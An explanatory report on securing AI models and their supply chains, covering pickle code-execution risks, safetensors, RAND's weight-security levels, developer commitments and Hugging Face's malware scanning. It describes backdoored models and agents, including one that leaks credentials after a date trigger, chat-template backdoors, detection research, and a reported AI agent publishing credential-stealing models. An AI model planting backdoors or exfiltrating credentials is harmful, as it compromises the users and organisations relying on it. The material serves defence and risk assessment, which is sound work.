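# Security posture management and risk scoring for AI models and their supply chains

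## What it means to treat an AI model as a security asset

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is the continuous work of listing an organisation's AI systems, checking them against security rules, ranking the risks and tracking the fixes. Risk scoring is the ranking step, which gives a model, a flaw or a supplier a number or grade so that people with limited time know where to start. Both grew out of older practices for ordinary software and cloud services. They have become a separate subject because organisations that use AI usually combine a model from one source with data and software from several others, and are responsible for the result. An AI system's supply chain is everything it depends on, from the training data to the companies that host it.

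Suppose a travel insurer wants a chatbot for its customers. An engineer downloads an open-weight language model from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public site for sharing models). Open-weight means that the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Together with the model's code, the weights determine what the model does. The engineer fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further, on two years of the insurer's support conversations and puts it on a rented cloud server behind a chat window. The chatbot can look up a policy and open a claim.

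In this ordinary deployment, the insurer runs a package that a stranger put together, has fine-tuned it on customers' correspondence, and lets it act on text from anyone who visits the website. In security, an asset is anything whose loss, leak or alteration would hurt the organisation. The model belongs on the insurer's list of assets alongside its customer database, partly because the fine-tuning cost money but mostly because of what the chatbot can access.

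### The parts of a model

"The model" is a loose term for a bundle of parts. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how open-weight models are distributed as packages of weights, text-processing settings and small programs, often in a single file. The insurer's chatbot relies on still more parts to answer a customer, and they fail in different ways.

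| Part | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | Thieves copy them; someone alters them to add hidden behaviour; outsiders extract training data |
| Configuration | Gives the model's layout and the location of related files | A changed entry points the loader at someone else's files |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Cut text into the units the model processes and mark who wrote what | An altered template inserts instructions that nobody at the insurer wrote |
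| Adapter | Adds a small set of fine-tuned weights on top of the base model | It brings hidden behaviour into a sound base model, or leaks the support chats behind it |
| Loading code | Builds the model in memory | It runs with the engineer's own access rights, whoever wrote it |
| System prompt | Puts standing instructions ahead of each conversation | A customer coaxes it out, or a careless edit drops a restriction |
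| Connected data | Supplies policies and help pages | Private records reach the wrong customer; planted text works as an instruction |
| Tools | Look up policies and open claims | A manipulated chatbot opens false claims or sends data out |
| Server | Runs all of the above | A flood of long requests takes the chatbot offline |

How much each row matters depends on the organisation. Theft of the weights is the main worry for a developer that keeps them secret, and the research organisation RAND built a scale for how well developers guard them. The insurer's base model is already public, so a thief gains only the fine-tuned part, though that may still be sensitive. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that cyber agencies from eight countries issued jointly in March 2026, warns that attackers may recover training data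 from a model that no longer has access to the original records. They may also be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

A model's configuration files and chat template deserve more suspicion than they usually get. A configuration file contains no program, but *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes a common entry in such files that specifies where to fetch the model. An attacker who edits this entry can send the user to a malicious model in another repository. Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant hidden behaviour in the chat template alone, without changing any weights.

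Loading code is rarer but riskier when present. Some models use a design that the standard software does not support, so their developers include Python files to build them, and the user has to set an option that lets those files run. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted 36,697 repositories with such code among 2.1 million on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. The share is small, but the paper's example is a well-known model, DeepSeek-R1.

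### Why opening a file can run a program

For years, people usually saved weights from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in a Python format called pickle. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that this apparent data file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and that Python carries them out in order as it opens the file.

Most of the instructions in a pickle file are harmless, such as those that store a piece of text or a number. Some import a function by name from Python's libraries, and another, called REDUCE, calls the imported function with whatever arguments the file supplies. Legitimate files need this to rebuild complicated objects. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can call, and Python's exec function runs any text as a program. An attacker can therefore run code of their choice by writing a file that imports exec and calls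 it with that code as a string.

Hugging Face demonstrates how a pickle file can run hidden code, using a file that holds one harmless sentence. Once a single malicious call is added, opening the file prints a taunt and then returns the sentence intact. A model file with such a call would still load its weights and the chatbot would still work, so the engineer would have no reason to suspect that a stranger's code had run on the server. The security firm Trail of Bits quotes the warning in Python's documentation in *Never a dill moment* (2021): "Never unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source."

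Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed as a replacement, removes the instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a text header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program reads the header and puts the numbers into memory. The format cannot express "import this" or "call that", so loading such a file will not run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*.

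That promise covers only the format, and a bug in the program that reads it could still break the promise. Hugging Face and two partners therefore paid Trail of Bits to look for such bugs. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the auditors found no critical flaw that led to code execution. They did find missing checks that allowed one file to pass as two different formats, which the maintainers fixed. EleutherAI also acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. The audit itself, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), reports that the tool for converting old PyTorch files was open to arbitrary code execution. Converting a pickle involves opening it, so engineers should convert old files on a machine that holds nothing of value.

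Safetensors is now the default on Hugging Face, and the eight-country guidance says that formats of this kind rarely have significant downsides, so it is an easy choice for the insurer. But it only addresses the risk of code running when the weights load. The same repository can still contain separate Python files, and a safetensors file can hold the weights of a model with a hidden purpose.

### Four kinds of bad model

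People use "malicious model" for several quite different problems, and a company that mixes them up will buy the wrong check.

A malicious model file attacks the computer that loads it, regardless of what the model would output. A scanner can look for such files by reading a pickle file's instructions without executing them and flagging suspicious imports. Hugging Face scans every upload this way and warns that the method is not foolproof.

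A vulnerable file contains code that was written carelessly, not maliciously, but that an attacker could later exploit. Ordinary code analysers can look for such code. Siddiq and colleagues ran one, Bandit, over the Hugging Face repositories with custom loading code, and it flagged 2,824 of them, or 7.7%. About 78% of its findings concerned a single low-severity habit, the use of Python's "assert" statement. A second analyser, Semgrep, flagged only 1,691 repositories, but roughly two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified involved opening untrusted data, which is much more serious. The number of findings alone is therefore a poor guide to risk. The researchers also tried four tools that look for malicious files, and these found nothing in the code that runs at loading. There may have been little to find, but the researchers point out that those tools mainly inspect saved model files and do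 not analyse the surrounding code.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and that only a particular trigger sets off. *SilentCall* (2026) describes one in an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The agent works normally until the system date is in 2026, then makes one extra tool call that sends out credentials. A company that tested it in December 2025 would have seen nothing wrong. A file scanner that looks for suspicious code would also miss the backdoor, because the behaviour is stored in the model's numerical weights.

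Finding backdoors means studying a model's weights or behaviour, and the results so far are mixed. In February 2026 Microsoft presented a scanner for open-weight language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The detection rate is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 of them about one time in eighteen. Microsoft's scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

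Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested other methods on roughly 800 backdoored models. They assumed a defender in about the insurer's position, who has the weights and a fair idea of what behaviour to fear, but no training data or clean copy of the model for comparison. Three automated searches for a trigger never recovered the planted one. A cruder method, which tries candidate words one at a time and ranks them by how often the bad behaviour follows, found it wherever the backdoor worked. However, the researchers had included the planted trigger among the 24,000 or so candidates. A real defender can't be sure the trigger is on the list, especially if it is a whole phrase or a style of writing. The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

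A tester may miss a model's hidden behaviour even with prompts close to the one that triggers it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats a hateful sentence when the prompt opens with a special deployment marker. The detection method found phrases close to the marker, which are a useful clue, but none of them triggered the behaviour. Someone typing in such guesses by hand would have seen only polite replies.

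A model can also be easy to manipulate even if nobody has tampered with it. A customer may find a wording that gets a chatbot to break its rules (a jailbreak), such as by promising a refund or revealing another person's policy. Testing for this weakness involves deliberately attacking the model with many wordings before customers do.

This last kind overlaps with backdoors. Hughes and colleagues found that the failed searches ended in general-purpose jailbreaks, and that poisoning left models broadly easy to jailbreak. They treat that weakness as a warning sign in itself. It seems a reasonable cause to look harder, but it doesn't prove poisoning, since unpoisoned models can also be jailbroken.

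### Severity and risk

Threat, vulnerability, exposure, severity and risk have distinct meanings here, though they sound interchangeable in ordinary speech. The *threat* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or individuals through an information system. A vulnerability, in the NIST definition that the industry group ND-ISAC quotes, is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. Exposure is how easily the threat can reach the weakness, for example from the open internet or only from inside a locked network. Severity is how bad the flaw would be if someone exploited it, which CVSS, the standard score for software flaws, rates from 0 to 10. Risk also depends on the particular system, and NIST treats it as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs.

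Suppose the software that runs the insurer's chatbot has a flaw that lets anyone who can send it a request read its memory. The insurer has one copy on a test machine with invented customers and no outside connection, and another that serves the public. The flaw has the same basic severity score in both. Using hypothetical figures, if an attack on the test copy has a 1% chance of happening this year and would cost €5,000 to clean up, the expected loss is €50. If an attack on the public copy has a 20% chance and would cost €1 million, the expected loss is €200,000, four thousand times as much.

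Nobody knows the 20% figure precisely, but that hardly matters here, because at 2% the public copy would still rank first by a factor of 400. When two risks have similar estimates, however, the same arithmetic produces a ranking that is mostly guesswork, and scores with decimal points can hide that.

### The posture cycle, and what AI adds to it

NIST defines *security posture* as the security status of an organisation's networks, information and systems, given the resources and capabilities it has to defend them and to react as things change. Because the organisation has to react to change, managing posture is a repeating cycle of listing assets, checking them, ranking the problems, fixing them and checking again.

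The insurer might start by listing the chatbot, the exact version of its base model, the adapter, the server and the databases the chatbot can query. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable form of this list, and finding systems that nobody declared is a separate skill. The insurer would then check the entries against rules, such as requiring weights to be in safetensors, loading code to be reviewed and stored support chats to be closed to the public. Engineers would rank the failures by risk, fix the riskiest first and run the checks again, because a fix can fail and a later update can undo it.

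The pattern comes from cloud security posture management (CSPM). The CyberWire's *Cloud Security Posture Management (CSPM) (noun)* (2023) tentatively traces the term to a 2019 paper by the research firm Gartner. CSPM tools compare a company's cloud environment with a set of good practices and known risks, according to TechTarget's *cloud security posture management (CSPM)*. The AI version, AI-SPM, followed a few years later. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) reported the cloud security company's launch of AI security tools on 16 November 2023, and its warning about "shadow AI", tools that staff adopt without the security department's knowledge. Wiz says it coined the term AI-SPM.

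Cloud configuration checks work well because reading a setting is usually enough to establish whether a rule is met. A program can confirm that a storage folder is private, for example, by reading its access setting. No setting records whether a chatbot will disclose another customer's policy. That depends on the weights, the system prompt, the connected data and the customer's wording. It can change when a colleague rewrites one sentence of the prompt or a supplier updates a hosted model, even though every configuration check still passes. The chatbot's behavior therefore has to be tested, and a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. The eight-country guidance accordingly calls for testing at the start and throughout a model's life, and for a register of approved versions, with fresh tests before each new version goes into use.

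Vendors disagree about how much of this AI-SPM includes. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* describes a narrow version, part of the company's cloud posture product, that covers generative AI applications on Azure and AWS and gives recommendations on identity, data security and internet exposure. A Microsoft community post calls it a sub-feature of cloud security posture management (CSPM) and lists runtime protection separately. Wiz's *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)* adds scans of models and training data but covers only cloud environments. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* has the broadest scope, which includes on-premises systems and live monitoring of prompts and answers. Rapid7's *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* includes runtime behaviour in its definition but says only that monitoring "may include" analysing it.

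Two products with the same label could therefore treat the insurer's chatbot differently. One that follows the narrow definition would detect that the server is open to the internet, but not that a customer was talking the chatbot into opening a false claim. Neither definition requires a product to find a trained backdoor that has not yet been triggered. NIST, which is outside the industry, may provide a common benchmark. It took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which has securing the components of AI systems as one of its three focus areas. Until a benchmark is settled, the insurer would do better to ask a vendor which of the four kinds of bad model its product can detect, and on what evidence.

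## How RAND rates the protection of model weights

The usual scale for rating how well developers protect private weights comes from RAND (2024) and runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5).

To build it, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for *Securing AI Model Weights*. They focused on weights because a thief who copies them gets the product of the whole investment. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief could also use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

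### Five attackers and five levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by a type of attacker. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can probably stop a criminal syndicate or a malicious employee. Nevo and colleagues describe the attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One, with some expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
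| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals (or one insider) | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

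RAND puts insiders and syndicates at the same level because defending against either takes a similar investment. An insider has much less money and skill than a syndicate but already has access. The assurance required is weaker at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority operations.

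To decide which defences belong at which level, Nevo and colleagues listed 38 routes to the weights, from unpatched software to an armed break-in. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each route is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5. A defence first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the route it blocks. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 4 for syndicates, so a programme against insider threats first appears at SL3. Picking up the signals that leak from a running machine scores 1 for everyone below a state agency, so protection against it starts at SL4. They treated this rule as a starting point and adjusted the lists of defences in further rounds with the experts.

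Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND's SL1 is roughly what a competent company gets from a modern cloud provider: a login step besides the password, restricted access to sensitive files and fairly regular software updates. At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated management system, and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover malicious insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level.

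At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, sensitive access needs approval from more than one person, and an elite outside team with access to the company's designs and code attacks the company to test its defenses. SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware. It calls for isolated storage with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine while working on it.

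At SL5, the developer keeps all weights, except copies in production use, disconnected from outside networks. Everyone who enters the storage site is supervised, and hardware and software come only from the developer or an extremely reliable source. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Why one open route sets the level

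Suppose a developer keeps its main copy of the weights in isolated storage that meets SL4, but a researcher puts a second copy on an ordinary cloud server, behind a password, to run an experiment. Anyone who steals the password gets the same weights as someone who defeats the isolated storage. RAND uses stray copies as its own example of this problem and scores them 2 even for amateur attackers. The developer may therefore be unable to claim even SL2, despite having paid for SL4 storage.

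A score that adds points would hide the gap. Give each of the 38 routes a mark for the highest level at which the developer has closed it, up to 4. With 37 routes at 4 and the stray copy at 1, the total is 149 out of 152, or 98%. RAND has no formula, but its reasoning comes close to taking the lowest mark instead of the sum:

level = min(m₁, m₂, …, m₃₈) = 1

The minimum is slightly too harsh, because some routes take an attacker only part of the way. Nevo and colleagues say that a single open route is enough "in most cases". In the other cases, extra layers of defence help, and RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a one-in-ten chance of failing (a made-up figure), an attacker would get through two layers one time in 100 and through four one time in 10,000. Those odds assume that the layers are independent, which four layers are not if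 one administrator can switch them all off, and that the attacker has to get through the layers at all, which isn't true of the stray copy.

A points system can show partial progress, whereas a developer that closes nine gaps out of ten may stay at the same RAND level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, grades developers' written safety plans by adding weighted marks. One developer scored 13% for deployment safeguards, nearly all of it from getting 25% on a criterion worth half the marks. But someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones mattered most, so a points system for protecting model weights would have a weak basis.

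A RAND level describes which attackers should fail to steal a model. It isn't a risk score, because it doesn't estimate how likely they are to try or what harm a stolen model would do, and RAND didn't specify which models need which level. The levels also cover only theft, so a model in SL4 storage could still have a backdoor from its training. Research ideas can leak separately from the weights, sometimes in one short conversation, so RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from July 2026, gives them their own five levels and lists 44 routes of attack.

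### What developers say and what outsiders have checked

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is the aim of SL3, and others have made no public security commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's conditional commitment to adopt measures based on RAND's report "if and when" its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The evaluators gave the developer 0% for quantitative security thresholds because it had none.

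In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a level on the company's own scale, with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and company computers run only approved programs. ASL-3's security target resembles RAND's SL3, but SL3 covers insiders as senior as a member of the research team, while Anthropic listed more sophisticated insider threats among the things it still had to work on.

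One of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because the weights are large, copying them then takes long enough for someone to notice. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected "over time" to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

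Anthropic's promises have since changed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The July 2026 version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the first group, Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it plans ambitious security research projects and closer monitoring of its internal work.

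Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that paused by itself might fall behind and leave the world less safe. Anthropic's mention of SL4 is therefore a recommendation, not a level the company has reached or promised.

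Anthropic's public roadmap, as of October 2026, sets a goal of hardening the company's internal systems by July 2027. It describes security as depending on the weakest link, but its target is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. By RAND's logic, that target doesn't fit the description well, because the weakest link could be among the improvements left undone.

There is much less outside evidence. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, the co-lead of a task force on SL5 estimated the developers' current levels, but first noted that these were "not publicly stated anywhere". The evaluation group METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on catastrophic risks. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. But that section is about whether the models could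 automate research, so the review does not assess how well the weights are protected. When the August report came out, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review and had not used it.

A stated safeguard can also lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this happened to a protection Anthropic had presented as central to ASL-3. The lapse affected filters on the model's answers, so it isn't evidence that the weights were exposed, but it is a reason to want more than a list of controls.

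The record of thefts doesn't settle much either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted one and arguably two leaks of leading models, from Meta and Mistral, but the two accounts are compatible if the people who leaked the models had legitimate access. Many of RAND's government experts also said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so a successful theft by a state might go unreported too.

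### Work on the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to make SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, reachable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the group's first draft of a standard, which RAND had said its own lists were not meant to be. The group wants leading developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

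In the draft, research and training run on a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, where only approved and signed code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Data too large for the limit has to be carried on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft raises the possibility that sites could train separately and exchange their updates by drive once a day.

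Much of this is unsolved. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for protections that the AI chip should control itself, and that chip makers' security models exclude physical attacks. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They thank security chiefs and engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but note that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsement. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked protection against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, and proposed research on hardware that would enforce it.

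### Judgement, secrecy and cost

Critics can fairly say that the levels rest on opinion. RAND's feasibility scores are a rough "center of mass" of what the experts thought, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes. Eighteen of the 32 worked or had worked at frontier AI organisations, so they had inside knowledge and, in many cases, a stake in how demanding the levels would be. But Nevo and colleagues can point to hundreds of real attacks that used these routes, and they rejected expert claims that known cases contradicted.

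That reply is more convincing for the lower levels than for the upper ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On the upper levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The researchers also did not build systems to each level and attack them, so SL4 and SL5 are best read as informed estimates of what might be enough.

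Secrecy is harder to overcome. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, and any developer would have the same reason to keep details secret. Ratings that outsiders compile from the internet wouldn't help much, because well-guarded weights shouldn't be visible from there. But developers can share details with some outsiders without making them public. SL3 already requires an outside team with access to designs and code, and a developer could publish which attackers the team imitated and whether it reached the weights, without revealing how. Verification is the most obvious gap for frontier developers. A later RAND study of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that security rules work when someone verifies compliance and can enforce it.

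The high levels would also slow research by an unknown amount. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes letting more people use the weights through interfaces that prevent copying. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though its update gave no figure. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

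The delay matters because the threat may arrive before the defences are ready. Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't produce this level of security, and proposes a national effort. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before the deadline for its hardening work. It recommends SL4 for the industry once models have that capability.

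## How Hugging Face scans model files and where flagged models end up

RAND's levels describe how well a developer keeps its weights from getting out. The travel insurer needs to know whether the model it downloaded for its chatbot is safe, because anyone with an account can post a model on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site in November 2026. Nobody can inspect that many by hand, so Hugging Face scans the files automatically and shows the results as labels beside them.

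### From upload to label

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every commit (an upload or change to a file) triggers a malware scan, which can take a few minutes.

Hugging Face runs two checks of its own, one of which uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. An outdated warning in Hugging Face's documentation says ClamAV doesn't cover attacks through pickle, a format that can run code when a file is opened. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has since extended it to detect such risks in common model formats.

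The other check scans pickle imports with an open-source tool called PickleScan. The site lists the functions that each file would import and highlights the suspicious ones. Hugging Face had an internal version of the tool and decided to work with the open-source project. The company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and does not actively audit Python packages, so a function missing from the unsafe list may never have been reviewed.

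Three outside companies add results from their own scans. One of them, Protect AI, joined in October 2024. Earlier that year, it had found 3,354 models on the site that used functions able to run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them (40%) as unsafe. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, covers several formats besides pickle. Its findings go into a public database, Insights DB, which Palo Alto Networks now hosts. A sample report from Palo Alto Networks sorts problems into deserialization threats (code that runs as the model loads), backdoor threats and runtime threats (code that runs while the model is in use). The database grades each model as safe, suspicious or unsafe. Anyone can dispute a finding, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*.

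JFrog, a software supply chain company, joined in March 2025. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code inside a model file isn't always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code does before raising an alarm. VirusTotal, a service that collects the results of many antivirus programs, followed in October 2025. Its check is the lightest of the three. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, xcid and bquintero explain that Hugging Face sends VirusTotal only a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so VirusTotal can report only on files it has already seen.

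Hugging Face shows these results next to each file and puts a warning on the whole repository if any scan has marked a file as unsafe. Several clean results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the checks overlap. For example, VirusTotal said it was adding support for PickleScan and for ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, so two badges may reflect the same test.

A missing badge can mean that the scan hasn't started, is still running or has failed, so it doesn't show that a file is clean. Qin, Li and colleagues examined 9,544 pickle files from popular repositories and found no valid Hugging Face result for 685 (7%).

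### What the label doesn't prevent

The label is on the model's web page, but a developer can download the model without opening that page, using one line of code that gives the model's name. Protect AI pointed out in 2024 that developers who did this received no warning about flagged files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that the usual software still neither warns a developer who loads a flagged model nor stops the load.

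Removing a repository is more effective than labelling it, but the removal can come late. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and stole data from Windows machines. It reached Hugging Face's trending list and passed 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face took it down. The count measures downloads rather than people, so the number of victims was probably much lower.

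Removing a model from Hugging Face also doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere. Düzgün scanned the whole site in November 2026 and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but an identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another model-sharing service, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Cornelißen identified the copy by its hash, without downloading the model. An organisation that keeps hashes of its own model files could check them the same way in seconds after a report like Düzgün's.

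Published attacks have also got past the scanners, as CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* and others have reported. In November 2026, JFrog uncovered a campaign in which an AI agent was publishing models that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) notes that one of the models drew no warning, although Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the day they appeared.

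The scans look for dangerous code, but a model can be dangerous without containing any. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Such a model could pass every file scan and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

### Lists of functions, or what the code would do

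The simplest scanners check the names of the functions that a pickle file imports. A scanner with a denylist flags only the functions on the list, so it misses dangerous ones that nobody thought to include. Using an allowlist instead, which flags every function not on the list, catches more attacks but also flags harmless models built in unusual ways.

Neither kind of list can distinguish between good and bad uses of the same function. For example, Python's getattr fetches a part of an object by name. YOLO, a popular family of models that detect objects in images, uses it while loading to fetch the function that runs the detector, but an attacker could use it to fetch a function that runs system commands.

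JFrog (2025) claimed that more than 96% of the models Hugging Face had marked unsafe because of pickle scanning were false alarms, and blamed many of them on getattr. It also counted more than 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and argued that users would learn to ignore the label. JFrog was launching a rival scanner at the time, so it had a commercial interest in making the existing ones look bad.

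A later academic study, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), found similar results in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of their pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". The researchers checked the 21 by hand and judged them all harmless. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used getattr in the ordinary way.

The program that loads a model can also enforce an allowlist by refusing any file that needs an unlisted function. This is safer than a label because it stops the code from running, but it also blocks some legitimate models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models.

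The alternative is to work out what a file would do with the functions it imports. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. It lets the normal machine-learning library find the pickle instructions inside the model file, then intercepts them before they run.
2. It carries out the routine instructions itself. Where the file would import an unlisted function, call it or alter something outside the model, DITTO records the operation and its inputs without performing it.
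3. It discards the parts of the record that have no bearing on those operations. This cuts the average record by 89%, from about 255,000 tokens (word fragments) to 28,000.
4. It gives the rest to a large language model, which judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model or doing something else.

For one malicious file, the full record had 258 steps and DITTO kept two. The file imported eval, a Python function that runs text as code, and called it on text the attacker had supplied. The language model labelled the file likely malicious because of that call, not merely because eval was present.

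### How accurate the scanners are

Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The harmless files include the 21 false alarms and the 685 files for which Hugging Face had no result, all of which the researchers checked by hand. Of the malicious files, 83 came from an earlier collection, and the researchers made the other nine with payloads that only printed a message. They ran DITTO three times and averaged the results because language models can give different answers to the same question.

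| Scanner | Basis for its verdict | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly a denylist | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | What the code would do | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.21 |

The rates for missed and wrongly flagged files exclude files that a scanner failed to process, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they were. ModelScan missed seven of the 92 malicious files and could not process another nine, so it caught 76. PickleScan's miss rate was 0%, but it failed to process at least seven of the malicious files, so it caught at most 85. DITTO caught all 92.

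DITTO's developers also designed the test, and some of their choices put competing scanners at a disadvantage. The test included 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly marked unsafe, which were bound to count against PickleScan because Hugging Face uses it. These files don't explain much of PickleScan's result, though, since it also flagged 22.8% of the files that had no Hugging Face label. Fickling's 99.5% false-alarm rate may be less fair. Qin and colleagues attribute it to a default allowlist that permits only a few of Python's built-in functions. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes changes that adapt Fickling to machine-learning files, and that version might produce fewer false alarms.

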